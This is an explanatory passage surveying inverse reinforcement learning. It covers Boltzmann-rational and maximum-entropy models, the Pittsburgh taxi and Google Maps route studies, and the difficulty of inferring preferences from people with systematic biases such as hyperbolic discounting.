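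Their example of an excluded agent has an *epsilon-greedy* policy, which takes a random action with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the action that seems best. It makes mistakes equally often whether they lose a little reward or a lot. Suppose such an agent has learned the way through the corridor but acts randomly 20% of the time. Half of its random actions also go right, so it goes right 90% of the time in every cell. A learner that assumes β = 10 would infer a gap of log(9)/10, or about 0.22, in all three cells. It would correctly learn that going right is better, but it would overestimate the importance of the choice in cell 1 almost threefold.

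A learner that knows about the random actions could use a different likelihood. As Bajgar and colleagues note, Bayesian IRL works with any model that gives the probability of an action for each reward, including one in which a rational expert occasionally deviates.

### How much data a noisy demonstrator requires

As β falls, the demonstrator becomes harder to tell from a coin flipper. Let Δ be the gap between the Q-values of two actions. When βΔ is small, the demonstrator picks the better action with a probability of about 1/2 + βΔ/4. Over n visits, the observed share of that action varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). For the preference to stand out by z standard deviations, the learner needs roughly

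n = 4z² / (βΔ)²

visits. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The table applies this to cell 2, where Δ is 0.171. For β = 10, it uses the exact probability because the approximation is poor there.

| β | Probability of right in cell 2 | Average return from cell 1 | Visits to cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.48 | about 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.43 | about 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5004 | 0.43 | about 5 million |

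Even with this many visits, the learner would detect the preference only about half the time. It would need about twice as many visits to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If β = 0, the learner can't detect the preference with any amount of data.

The gap matters as much as β. A choice with ten times as much at stake needs about a hundredth as many visits, so an engineer with a noisy demonstrator should collect examples of decisions with serious consequences. Levine and colleagues likewise note that behaviour in their model is more predictable when the stakes are high.

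Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general limit with the same dependence on β. Their learner chooses the state in which it wants to see the demonstrator act. It aims for a policy that, with high probability, has an expected return within ε of the optimum. The expected number of demonstrations is at most proportional to

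1 / (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²

For small β, this is roughly 1/(β(1 − γ)ε)², so halving β quadruples the limit. Bajgar and colleagues say this is the first such guarantee for a learner that chooses its demonstrations and has a demonstrator who makes mistakes. But the limit is very loose. For the corridor with β = 10 and a target of ε = 0.1 with 90% confidence, it is several hundred thousand demonstrations. In an experiment on a much larger 10 × 10 grid with β = 4, one version of their method reached the same target after about 50 single-action demonstrations.

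### Why β and the size of the reward can't be separated

In the likelihood, β only multiplies the Q-values, so a demonstrator with β = 10 and a prize of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and a prize of 10.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same problem in two-player games. An observer can't distinguish a careful player in a low-stakes game from an erratic player in a high-stakes one. They fix the overall size of the reward in advance, estimate the ratio of the reward to the noise, and then use the fixed size to separate the two. They prove that this works only if the players don't choose uniformly at random and the observed choices depend on every component of the reward. If the fixed size is wrong, the estimated relative importance of the components is still correct, but the estimates of the reward's size and the noise are both wrong by the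 same factor.

The size of the reward often doesn't affect the best policy, but it matters when an engineer wants to weigh the inferred reward against a known cost. If each trip through the corridor uses electricity worth 0.2, the trip is worthwhile for a prize of 1 but not for a prize of 0.1.

A prior on the reward also sets the reward's scale, so a Bayesian learner can estimate β and the reward together. The estimate of β is then only as reliable as the prior's assumption about how large rewards usually are.

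Another solution is to measure β on a task with a known reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave people a reward to pursue, found the β that best explained their actions, and then used that β to infer other rewards.

A single β may not be enough if the demonstrator pays more attention to some parts of the task than to others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of the reward, and lets these values change after the robot asks the demonstrator to focus on features that the first demonstrations left unclear.

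### Assuming too high or too low a value of β

Skalse and Abate proved that, with unlimited data, assuming the wrong positive value of β only rescales the inferred reward. By contrast, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that the Boltzmann model isn't robust to even a small error in the assumed discount factor.

The assumed β matters much more when data are limited or the prior prevents rescaling. The table shows how strongly the eight right moves and two left moves in cell 2 favour a prize of 1 over indifference, for different assumed values of β.

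| Assumed β | Odds for the true reward against indifference |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 6 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 to 700 billion |

If the assumed β is too low, the learner underweights the evidence, but the odds still favour the true reward. If it is too high, the learner treats the two mistakes as almost impossible under the true reward, and the odds favour that reward only until the assumed β reaches about 19, less than twice the true value. A learner that could consider smaller prizes would avoid the error at β = 100 by inferring a prize of about 0.08.

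Ghosal and colleagues prove that the problem is general. When the demonstrator makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the demonstrator is perfect, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes. They therefore recommend assuming a lower β when in doubt.

Their simulations on small grids support this advice. When the demonstrator was very noisy, a learner with a default β of 1 did much worse than one with a measured β, which performed about as well as a learner with the true value. In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Measuring β improved what the learner inferred from these demonstrations. It made little difference when people only had to choose between two trajectories, which they did almost perfectly.

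Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar asymmetry with a newer algorithm, QVIRL. They tried every combination of four true and four assumed values of β, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Underestimating β slightly was generally better than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, the best results came from assuming a β below the true one.

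### Larger tasks

Random walks such as PolicyWalk and ValueWalk become too slow when a task has many dimensions. QVIRL instead trains a neural network to output an approximate posterior over Q-values, with a mean and a spread for each. The rearranged Bellman equation then converts this into a distribution over rewards. Training makes the demonstrated actions likely while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

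Bajgar and colleagues first tested whether QVIRL's uncertainty was accurate. They used 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five short demonstrations in each and β = 2. QVIRL's 90% ranges contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100, QVIRL's policies scored 71 and ValueWalk's 75.

They then gave QVIRL 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games, with only the screen images as input. In the table, a perfect score in Pong is 21.

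| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn, a non-Bayesian method | 20.0 | 740 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

This was the first time a Bayesian IRL method had learned from raw images. The demonstrators were well-trained programs with added Boltzmann noise, and QVIRL received the correct β. The games therefore tested whether the method could handle large inputs, but not whether it could learn from half-trained players.

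A learner can also use the posterior to judge when it has seen enough demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) draws many rewards from the posterior and calculates how much return the robot's current policy would lose under each. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the loss is acceptably small for, say, 95% of the sampled rewards. On a 5 × 5 grid with optimal demonstrations, the estimated limit on the loss came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

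Until then, the learner has to choose which demonstration to request next. One earlier method picks states where the learner finds the demonstrator's actions hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues show how this can fail on a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. Every action there has the same result, so the demonstrator chooses at random and stays unpredictable however often the learner watches. The earlier method picked the jail cell every time, which gave the learner no useful information. Their own method picks the demonstration that should reveal most about errors in the learner's current policy, and it found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

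## Taxi drivers: inferring rewards by maximum entropy

Taxi drivers know the city well and usually want to reach the destination quickly, but they still take some routes that are hard to explain. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) tested a new way of inferring rewards from such behaviour on the routes of 25 drivers in Pittsburgh. Like Bayesian IRL, the method treats mistakes that lose more reward as rarer, but it assigns probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), a later version became the most popular form of IRL.

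### Why imperfect routes cause trouble for earlier methods

Maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a clear margin. Suppose a driver makes the same trip five times, taking the highway four times and a back street once. No reward can make each route clearly better than the other. Ziebart and colleagues say drivers are often inconsistent like this, either because they make mistakes or because the map leaves out something they can see, such as a traffic jam.

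Abbeel and Ng's feature matching avoids this problem, because a mixture of policies can reproduce the average of inconsistent routes. But many mixtures have the same average. A companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by circling on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges in one trip, then avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others.

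### The maximum-entropy solution

The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, from all the probability distributions that match the data, the one with the highest entropy, which here means the one that spreads probability most evenly over routes. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the feature totals. As a formal justification, Gleave and Toyer mention that this choice minimises the worst-case expected prediction error, measured by log loss, when the true distribution could be any of those that match the data.

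Let f(τ) be the list of feature totals for route τ, such as its miles of interstate and its number of left turns. We want the probabilities P(τ) that maximise

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

while matching the drivers' average feature totals and adding up to 1. The standard method for such problems introduces one multiplier for each constraint. Call the multipliers for the features w and the multiplier for the sum λ. Setting the derivative for each route to zero gives:

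−log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives:

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all routes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers w act as reward weights, and w · f(τ) is the total reward of the route. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The formula has no separate β, because changing β would only rescale the weights.

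### Fitting the weights

The learner chooses the weights that make the drivers' routes most probable. The average log-probability of those routes is w · f̄ − log Z(w), where f̄ is the drivers' average feature totals. Its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is:

observed average totals − expected average totals

If the drivers use more interstate than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on interstate miles, and if they use less, it lowers the weight. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-probability of the drivers' routes has no local peaks below its maximum, so small adjustments of this kind lead to the weights that make those routes most probable.

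For example, suppose a trip has three stages, and at each stage the driver takes either a main road or a side street. The two roads rejoin before the next stage. The only feature is the number of main roads taken. With a weight of 0, all eight routes are equally likely and the model predicts an average of 1.5 main roads. If the drivers average 2.4, the gradient is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 and the weight rises. At a weight of 2, the model would predict about 2.6, so the weight would fall. It settles at log(4), about 1.39, where the model takes the main road 80% of the time at each stage, as the drivers do.

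### Adding up routes without listing them

A real city has far too many routes to list. The algorithm instead calculates Z(s), the total of exp(reward) over all routes from state s to the destination, by working backwards:

1. Set Z to 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else.
2. **Backward pass.** For each state, add up exp(R(s, a)) × Z(s′) over its actions, where s′ is the next state. Use the sum as the new Z(s), and repeat many times.
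3. Calculate the probability of each action as its share of that sum.
4. **Forward pass.** Start with a probability of 1 at the origin and move it through the network according to these action probabilities, counting the expected visits to each road.
5. Multiply the visits by each road's features to get the expected totals.

Suppose one road leads directly from A to B, with a reward of −2, and another leads from A to a junction C, with a reward of −1. Two roads lead from C to B, each with a reward of −1, so the three routes from A to B each have a total reward of −2.

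In the backward pass, Z(C) is 2 × exp(−1), or about 0.74. At A, the road to C contributes exp(−1) × 0.74, or about 0.27, and the direct road contributes exp(−2), or about 0.14. The driver therefore heads for C with probability 2/3. In the forward pass, that 2/3 is split equally between the two roads out of C, so each of the three routes has a probability of 1/3.

### Choosing between routes or between actions

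The Boltzmann model of Bayesian IRL assigns different probabilities to the routes on this map. Two roads leave A, and the best continuation along each is worth −2, so the driver takes the direct road half the time and each of the other two routes a quarter of the time. On the way back, three equally good roads leave B, so each route has a probability of 1/3. A route's probability therefore depends on the direction of travel.

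Ziebart and colleagues use a similar map to argue against action-level models, which give lower probabilities to routes that pass through more junctions. As a result, the best route may not be the most probable. If the direct road had a reward of −2.5, an action-level model with β = 1 would still give it a probability of 38%, compared with 31% for each of the better routes.

Whole-route models have their own weakness when routes overlap. If the two roads from C differ by only one block, most drivers would think of them as one option, but the maximum-entropy model still gives them two-thirds of the trips. Economists know this problem well. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that maximum-entropy IRL for routes is mathematically equivalent to recursive logit, a route model from economics. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) say in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization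 Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* that logit models reproduce drivers' choices poorly when the routes overlap heavily.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues recorded the taxis by GPS for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The drivers' experience ranged from one month to 40 years. The researchers matched the recordings to a map with over 300,000 road segments and divided them into about 13,000 trips, treating each long stop as the end of a trip. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

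Each route had 22 features, which measured the miles on each type of road, in each speed category and with each number of lanes, and counted the turns of each kind. The weights were the same for every destination, so the researchers could infer a single reward from all the trips. To save time, they compared each route with a limited set of reasonably good alternatives instead of every possible one.

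The test was to predict a driver's route from its start and destination.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-level model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-level model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

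The maximum-entropy model's advantage over the action-level model is statistically significant but small. The models differ more in the probabilities they assign to routes, with the maximum-entropy model making a typical route about 2.9 times as probable as the action-level model did. Accurate probabilities matter for tasks such as guessing a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which the maximum-entropy model can do with Bayes' theorem.

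The companion study added features for the time of day, accidents, congestion and closures, and a separate adjustment for each road segment. The share of distance matched rose to 82.6%, but part of this gain may come from extra data, since the researchers now trained on 80% of the trips. In a cleaner comparison, adding the time and traffic information raised the accuracy of predicting the next turn from 91.0% to 93.2%.

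These tests measure how well a model predicts drivers' routes, not whether its routes are good, so a model that reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, mistakes included, would get a perfect score. Ziebart and colleagues chose prediction because the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess.

### What feature matching guarantees

At the best weights, the model's average feature totals equal the drivers', so the model has the same guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's method. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward also depends on something outside the features, such as scenery, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error this causes in any state.

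The guarantee is only that the fitted model performs as well as the drivers. In the three-stage example, the model averages 2.4 main roads, as the drivers do, while a planner that optimises the inferred reward takes all three. The planner outperforms the drivers if main roads are better, but does worse than they do if they use main roads out of habit and the side streets are better.

Fitting one set of reward weights to many people can also fail when each person is skilled at only part of the task.

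### What the method infers from random routes

Suppose the drivers in the three-stage example choose every road by coin flip, so each of the eight routes has a probability of 1/8. A weight of zero gives the same probabilities, because exp(0) is 1 for every route. In a long log, the observed and expected totals are therefore equal at this weight, so the gradient is zero and the learner stops there. The same is true for any number of features if all routes have the same number of steps and offer the same number of choices at each step. A feature with the same total on every route doesn't affect the predictions, whatever its weight, so its weight would stay at its starting value of zero.

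When routes offer different numbers of choices, random driving can look like a preference. On the map with the junction, a driver who flips a coin at A and again at C takes the direct road half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time. To match these frequencies, the maximum-entropy model has to give the direct road log(2), or about 0.69, more reward than each of the others. A planner using this reward would always take the direct road, although the driver had no preference. An action-level model would correctly infer indifference if the driver flipped coins for that reason.

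### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The taxi study treated the road network as deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. For settings where actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues proposed multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its transitions. This assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and the method can go badly wrong when the effect is larger.

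Gleave and Toyer show this with an agent that can take a safe route to a goal worth 1 or try a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of exp(1), or about 2.7. The successful shortcut has half that weight, and the failed one has almost none. The model therefore predicts that the agent will try the shortcut a third of the time, although the shortcut's average reward is −49.5. In effect, the model treats good luck as something the agent can choose. If the successful shortcut were worth 3, the predicted share would rise to 79%.

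The error arises because the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment as well as the agent's choices. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain results. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes each one. For a Markov decision process, this gives the agent that receives a bonus for randomness, with β = 1. Its Bellman equation replaces the highest Q-value in each state with a "soft" maximum:

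V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

As before, the agent chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). In the shortcut example, Q is 1 for the safe route and −49.5 for the shortcut, so the predicted probability of trying the shortcut falls to about 1 in 10²². When the outcome of every action is certain, the two methods are the same.

### From one city to Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to a road network with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. Worldwide, accuracy for car trips was 49.6%, up from 42.8% for a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For mopeds and scooters in a smaller group of cities, it was 55.6%, up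 from 44.8%.

Learning a reward instead of a policy was essential at this scale, because a policy must specify a choice at each junction for every possible destination. With a reward, Google can store only one number for each turn in advance and give these numbers to a fast route-finding program.

The researchers also connected three existing methods through an algorithm called RHIP, which considers all possible continuations for a set number of steps, then assumes that the driver follows the best route. With an unlimited number of steps it becomes maximum-entropy IRL, with one step it becomes the action-level model, and with none it becomes maximum margin planning. Using ten steps gave the best accuracy and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many options nearby and making rough estimates beyond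 that.

The table gives the accuracy for car trips in nine test cities.

| Method | Simple weighted sum of features | Best reward model tried |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Action-level model | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

A more detailed reward improved accuracy by about 5 or 6 percentage points, far more than switching between the last three methods did. The researchers count RHIP's lead of 0.2 points over maximum entropy as statistically significant, but their threshold (p < 0.122) is looser than the usual 0.05.

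Maximum-entropy training was also unstable when rewards were close to zero. The total Z includes routes with loops, so it sums over infinitely many routes and becomes infinite if the penalty for each step is too small. In the corridor without discounting, for example, the penalty has to be more than about 0.59 per step. Barnes and colleagues managed this problem by choosing starting values and learning rates carefully.

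The most detailed reward model had a separate adjustment for every road segment, 360 million parameters in all. In Nottingham, the map listed a good route as private property because of a gate that never closes. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the penalty for private property. This improved the directions, but the bonus reflects an error in Google's data rather than drivers' preferences.

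The trips may also be a biased record of what drivers want. They came from people using Google's navigation, and Tran and colleagues point out that the platform had therefore helped select the routes. A driver who follows the suggested route may simply trust the app. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that even after they filtered out poor routes, some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences.

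### Random mistakes or different perceptions

Kim and colleagues explain why routes vary without assuming that drivers choose randomly. In their model, each driver perceives a penalty for using each road and takes the route with the lowest total. A neural network predicts these penalties from the driver's past speed and acceleration, the trip details and the traffic. They tested the model on a dataset of 131,792 trips in Seoul. They measured overlap as the number of road segments that the predicted and actual routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

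Their model had an average overlap of 0.666, compared with 0.422 for recursive logit and 0.445 for adversarial IRL, a neural-network method developed from the maximum-entropy one. The scoring favoured the other two methods, because each could generate 30 routes and was scored only on the one closest to the driver's. But they were also given less information about each trip. Google's maximum-entropy model reached an overlap of about 0.71 on Google's own data, so the low scores in Seoul may be due more to how the researchers set up the other methods than to the methods themselves.

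The results are also only weak evidence that drivers perceive costs differently. Removing the information about each driver's habits lowered the overlap only from 0.666 to 0.660, although it fell more, from 0.835 to 0.801, on trips where drivers had chosen many different routes. Removing the penalty that kept perceived costs close to measured travel times had a larger effect, lowering the overlap to 0.505. The model needs some such constraint because many sets of costs give the same route the lowest total cost.

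Tran and colleagues find that research on learned route choice has produced good evidence about how well models predict routes, including routes to destinations left out of training, but much less about what happens when a city changes its roads or prices. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike the toll, or may have to drop a child at school on the way. Both explanations fit the same route, but abolishing the toll would change the route only in the first case.

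## People whose mistakes are systematic

The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models treat mistakes as random, so a learner can usually identify the better action from enough observations. But people also make mistakes that go the same way every time. A smoker may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a learner that assumes all mistakes are random will infer that the smoker prefers to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how a learner can avoid this error if its model includes the kind of mistake the person makes.

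### A donut shop on the way to a café

In their example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. The distances and other numbers here are simplified. A donut shop is 3 steps from Alice's starting point. In the other direction, a road leads to a vegetarian café 7 steps away. Three steps along that road is a junction, and a second, identical donut shop is 1 step down the side street. Alice sets off towards the café, turns at the junction and buys a donut.

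The walk makes little sense whichever food Alice prefers, because the first donut shop was closer. *Hyperbolic discounting* can explain it. In this model, a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value, so its value rises steeply just before the person reaches it. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Suppose Alice values the café at 22 and a donut at 10.

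| Where Alice is | Value of the nearest donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 22/8 = 2.75 |
| Junction | 10/2 = 5 | 22/5 = 4.4 |

Alice prefers the café when she sets out, but prefers the donut when she reaches the junction. With ordinary discounting, each step along the road would multiply the values of the café and the second donut shop by the same factor, 1/γ, so she would never change her mind on the way.

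Evans and colleagues call Alice a *naive* planner because she doesn't foresee the change. Beth, a *sophisticated* planner, has the same tastes but expects to give in at the junction, so she avoids the donut shop by taking a longer route to the café.

Suppose a learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 0.9^d. It compares Alice's true preferences with the reverse, in which a donut is worth 22 and the café 10. If we count only the choices at the start and the junction, Alice's walk has a probability of about 0.4% under her true preferences and 17% under the reverse, so the learner favours the wrong preferences by 40 to 1. If Alice makes the same walk on three days, the odds rise to about 64,000 to 1.

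Evans and colleagues' model allows for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs as well as noise, and infers them together with the preferences. If we assume that Alice knows the area, the model gives two possible explanations for a single walk like this one. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the café more than donuts, but not by too much. With the numbers above, a naive Alice must value the café between 20 and 25. Below 20 she would have gone to the first donut shop, and above 25 she would have walked past the second.

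The researchers also gave the model three episodes in which the same person chose donuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's long route to the café. The model assigned a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts and had to treat the trip to the café as noise.

When 50 people judged the same three episodes, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion could have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the person liked the café, and then rated temptation as the best explanation for a walk like Alice's. These experiments compare the model with people's intuitions, but they can't show that either is right, because Alice is fictional and has no true preferences to check.

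Without earlier evidence about the person's tastes, both the model and the human judges rated other explanations above temptation. For example, Alice may not have known about the first donut shop, or may have liked the second one better.

### Opposite rewards from the same behaviour

Each explanation of Alice's walk combines preferences with a way of turning them into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the latter a *planner* in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. IRL tries to invert the planner, which is a function from rewards to policies, and most IRL methods fix it in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer when it has to work out both the planner and the reward.

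Suppose a person in the corridor always goes right. At least five combinations fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the policy with the highest return | 1 for entering the goal |
| Chooses the policy with the lowest return | −1 for entering the goal |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every move right |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every move right |
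| Always goes right, whatever the reward | 0, or any other reward |

The last row proves that for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

This is a more serious problem than potential shaping. Rewards that differ only by shaping have the same best policy, but in the first two rows the person has opposite preferences about reaching the goal. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged in every environment.

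Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the possible harm is large, using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about false reward signals. For any policy a robot follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which that policy loses at least half as much return as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't exclude a planner that always makes the worst choice, even though such a planner seems contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both.

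If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, a short program can apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. We can build the explanations in the last three rows of the table from the policy with only a few extra instructions, such as "always do what the policy does, and set the reward to 0". These degenerate explanations are therefore always close to the simplest possible.

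Reversing an explanation of a person's behavior adds only two minus signs, one to the goals and one to the planning. If a sensible account of the person's biases and goals takes a million bits to write down, an account in which the person wants the opposite and plans to fail also takes about a million bits.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **Any function can be a planner.** If the learner may consider only planners that usually do well by their own reward, the reversed ones disappear.
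- **The programming language is reasonable.** Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The proof requires a language that can express steps such as "reverse the sign" briefly.
- **The sensible explanation is complex.** Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. They point out that a full account of human bias would need many specific facts, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational.

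Without the conjecture, the sensible explanation might be as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still wouldn't favour it. The tie between opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want or how well they plan. They reason that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. The theorem therefore rules out inferring preferences without any such assumptions, but not inferring them with modest ones.

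### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, with a map and a reward as input and a policy as output. Once trained, the network can also work in reverse, by adjusting the reward until the predicted policy matches the observed one. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and then tried two ways of avoiding the impossibility result:

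- **Known rewards.** The network first learned the planner from 7,000 maps with known rewards. It then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others.
- **Near-optimal planning.** The network saw no true rewards for the demonstrator. It started as a copy of an optimal planner, and the researchers then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

The demonstrators were simulated planners of six kinds, including naive, sophisticated and overconfident ones, each tested with and without Boltzmann noise. The researchers measured how much of the maximum possible reward an optimal planner would earn if it planned with the inferred reward.

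| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Learn from near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the average fell to 2.6% when the researchers removed the near-optimal start. The impossibility result predicts this, because without that start nothing in the training favored a reward over its opposite.

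The last column shows the results when an exact calculation designed for an optimal demonstrator replaces the network. This calculation did better than both learning methods on every biased demonstrator without noise, even though it wrongly assumed the demonstrator was optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that this assumption can do little harm because a learner that makes it can still identify the best square if the demonstrator eventually reaches it. Going to that square earns most of the available reward, so the test is fairly lenient towards wrong models.

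For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%, so using a network lost about 11 points. Learning the planner gained an average of 7 to 10 points over assuming Boltzmann rationality, so the two effects are similar in size, although Shah and colleagues say that the loss dwarfs the benefit. A more accurate network might make the approach worthwhile.

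### When a bias reveals more than good choices

A learner that already knows the bias has an easier task. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represented biases as changes to the Bellman equation, simulated people with each bias, and ran exact Bayesian inference on the resulting behaviour. For example, a simulated optimist replaces the true transition probabilities with more favourable ones, and a short-sighted planner looks only a few steps ahead.

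In small random environments, seven of the eight biases tested could make the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did, if the bias had the right strength and the learner modelled it correctly. A rational person may act the same way under many different rewards, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Alice's lapse helps rule out some of those rewards. If she had gone straight to the café without being tempted, we would know only that she preferred it enough to make the walk. Because she gave in, we also know an upper limit on how much she preferred it.

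Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one applied. A driver who planned only 3 steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and merged otherwise. This gave the learner about one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possible rewards.

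These gains disappeared when the learner used the wrong model of the person. If it treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with less accurate beliefs about the reward than it started with. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

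A roughly correct model of the demonstrator's bias was often enough to improve on assuming Boltzmann rationality. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better. A learner could do better even if it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning limit.

### From errors in the model to errors in the reward

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

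Their construction uses continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. Suppose the learner's model of a person is exactly right except in a tiny interval around each action in the data. Under one extreme reward, the person is far more likely to choose actions in these intervals than the model predicts. The intervals are so narrow that the person's policy and the model's are almost identical overall. But all the data fall inside them, so the learner can infer a reward near the opposite extreme. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the bias around the particular data.

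They also proved a more encouraging result. Let θ be the numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ the learner's estimate. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the learner's model of it, averaged over the states the person visits. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. Halving D halves the upper limit on the squared error.

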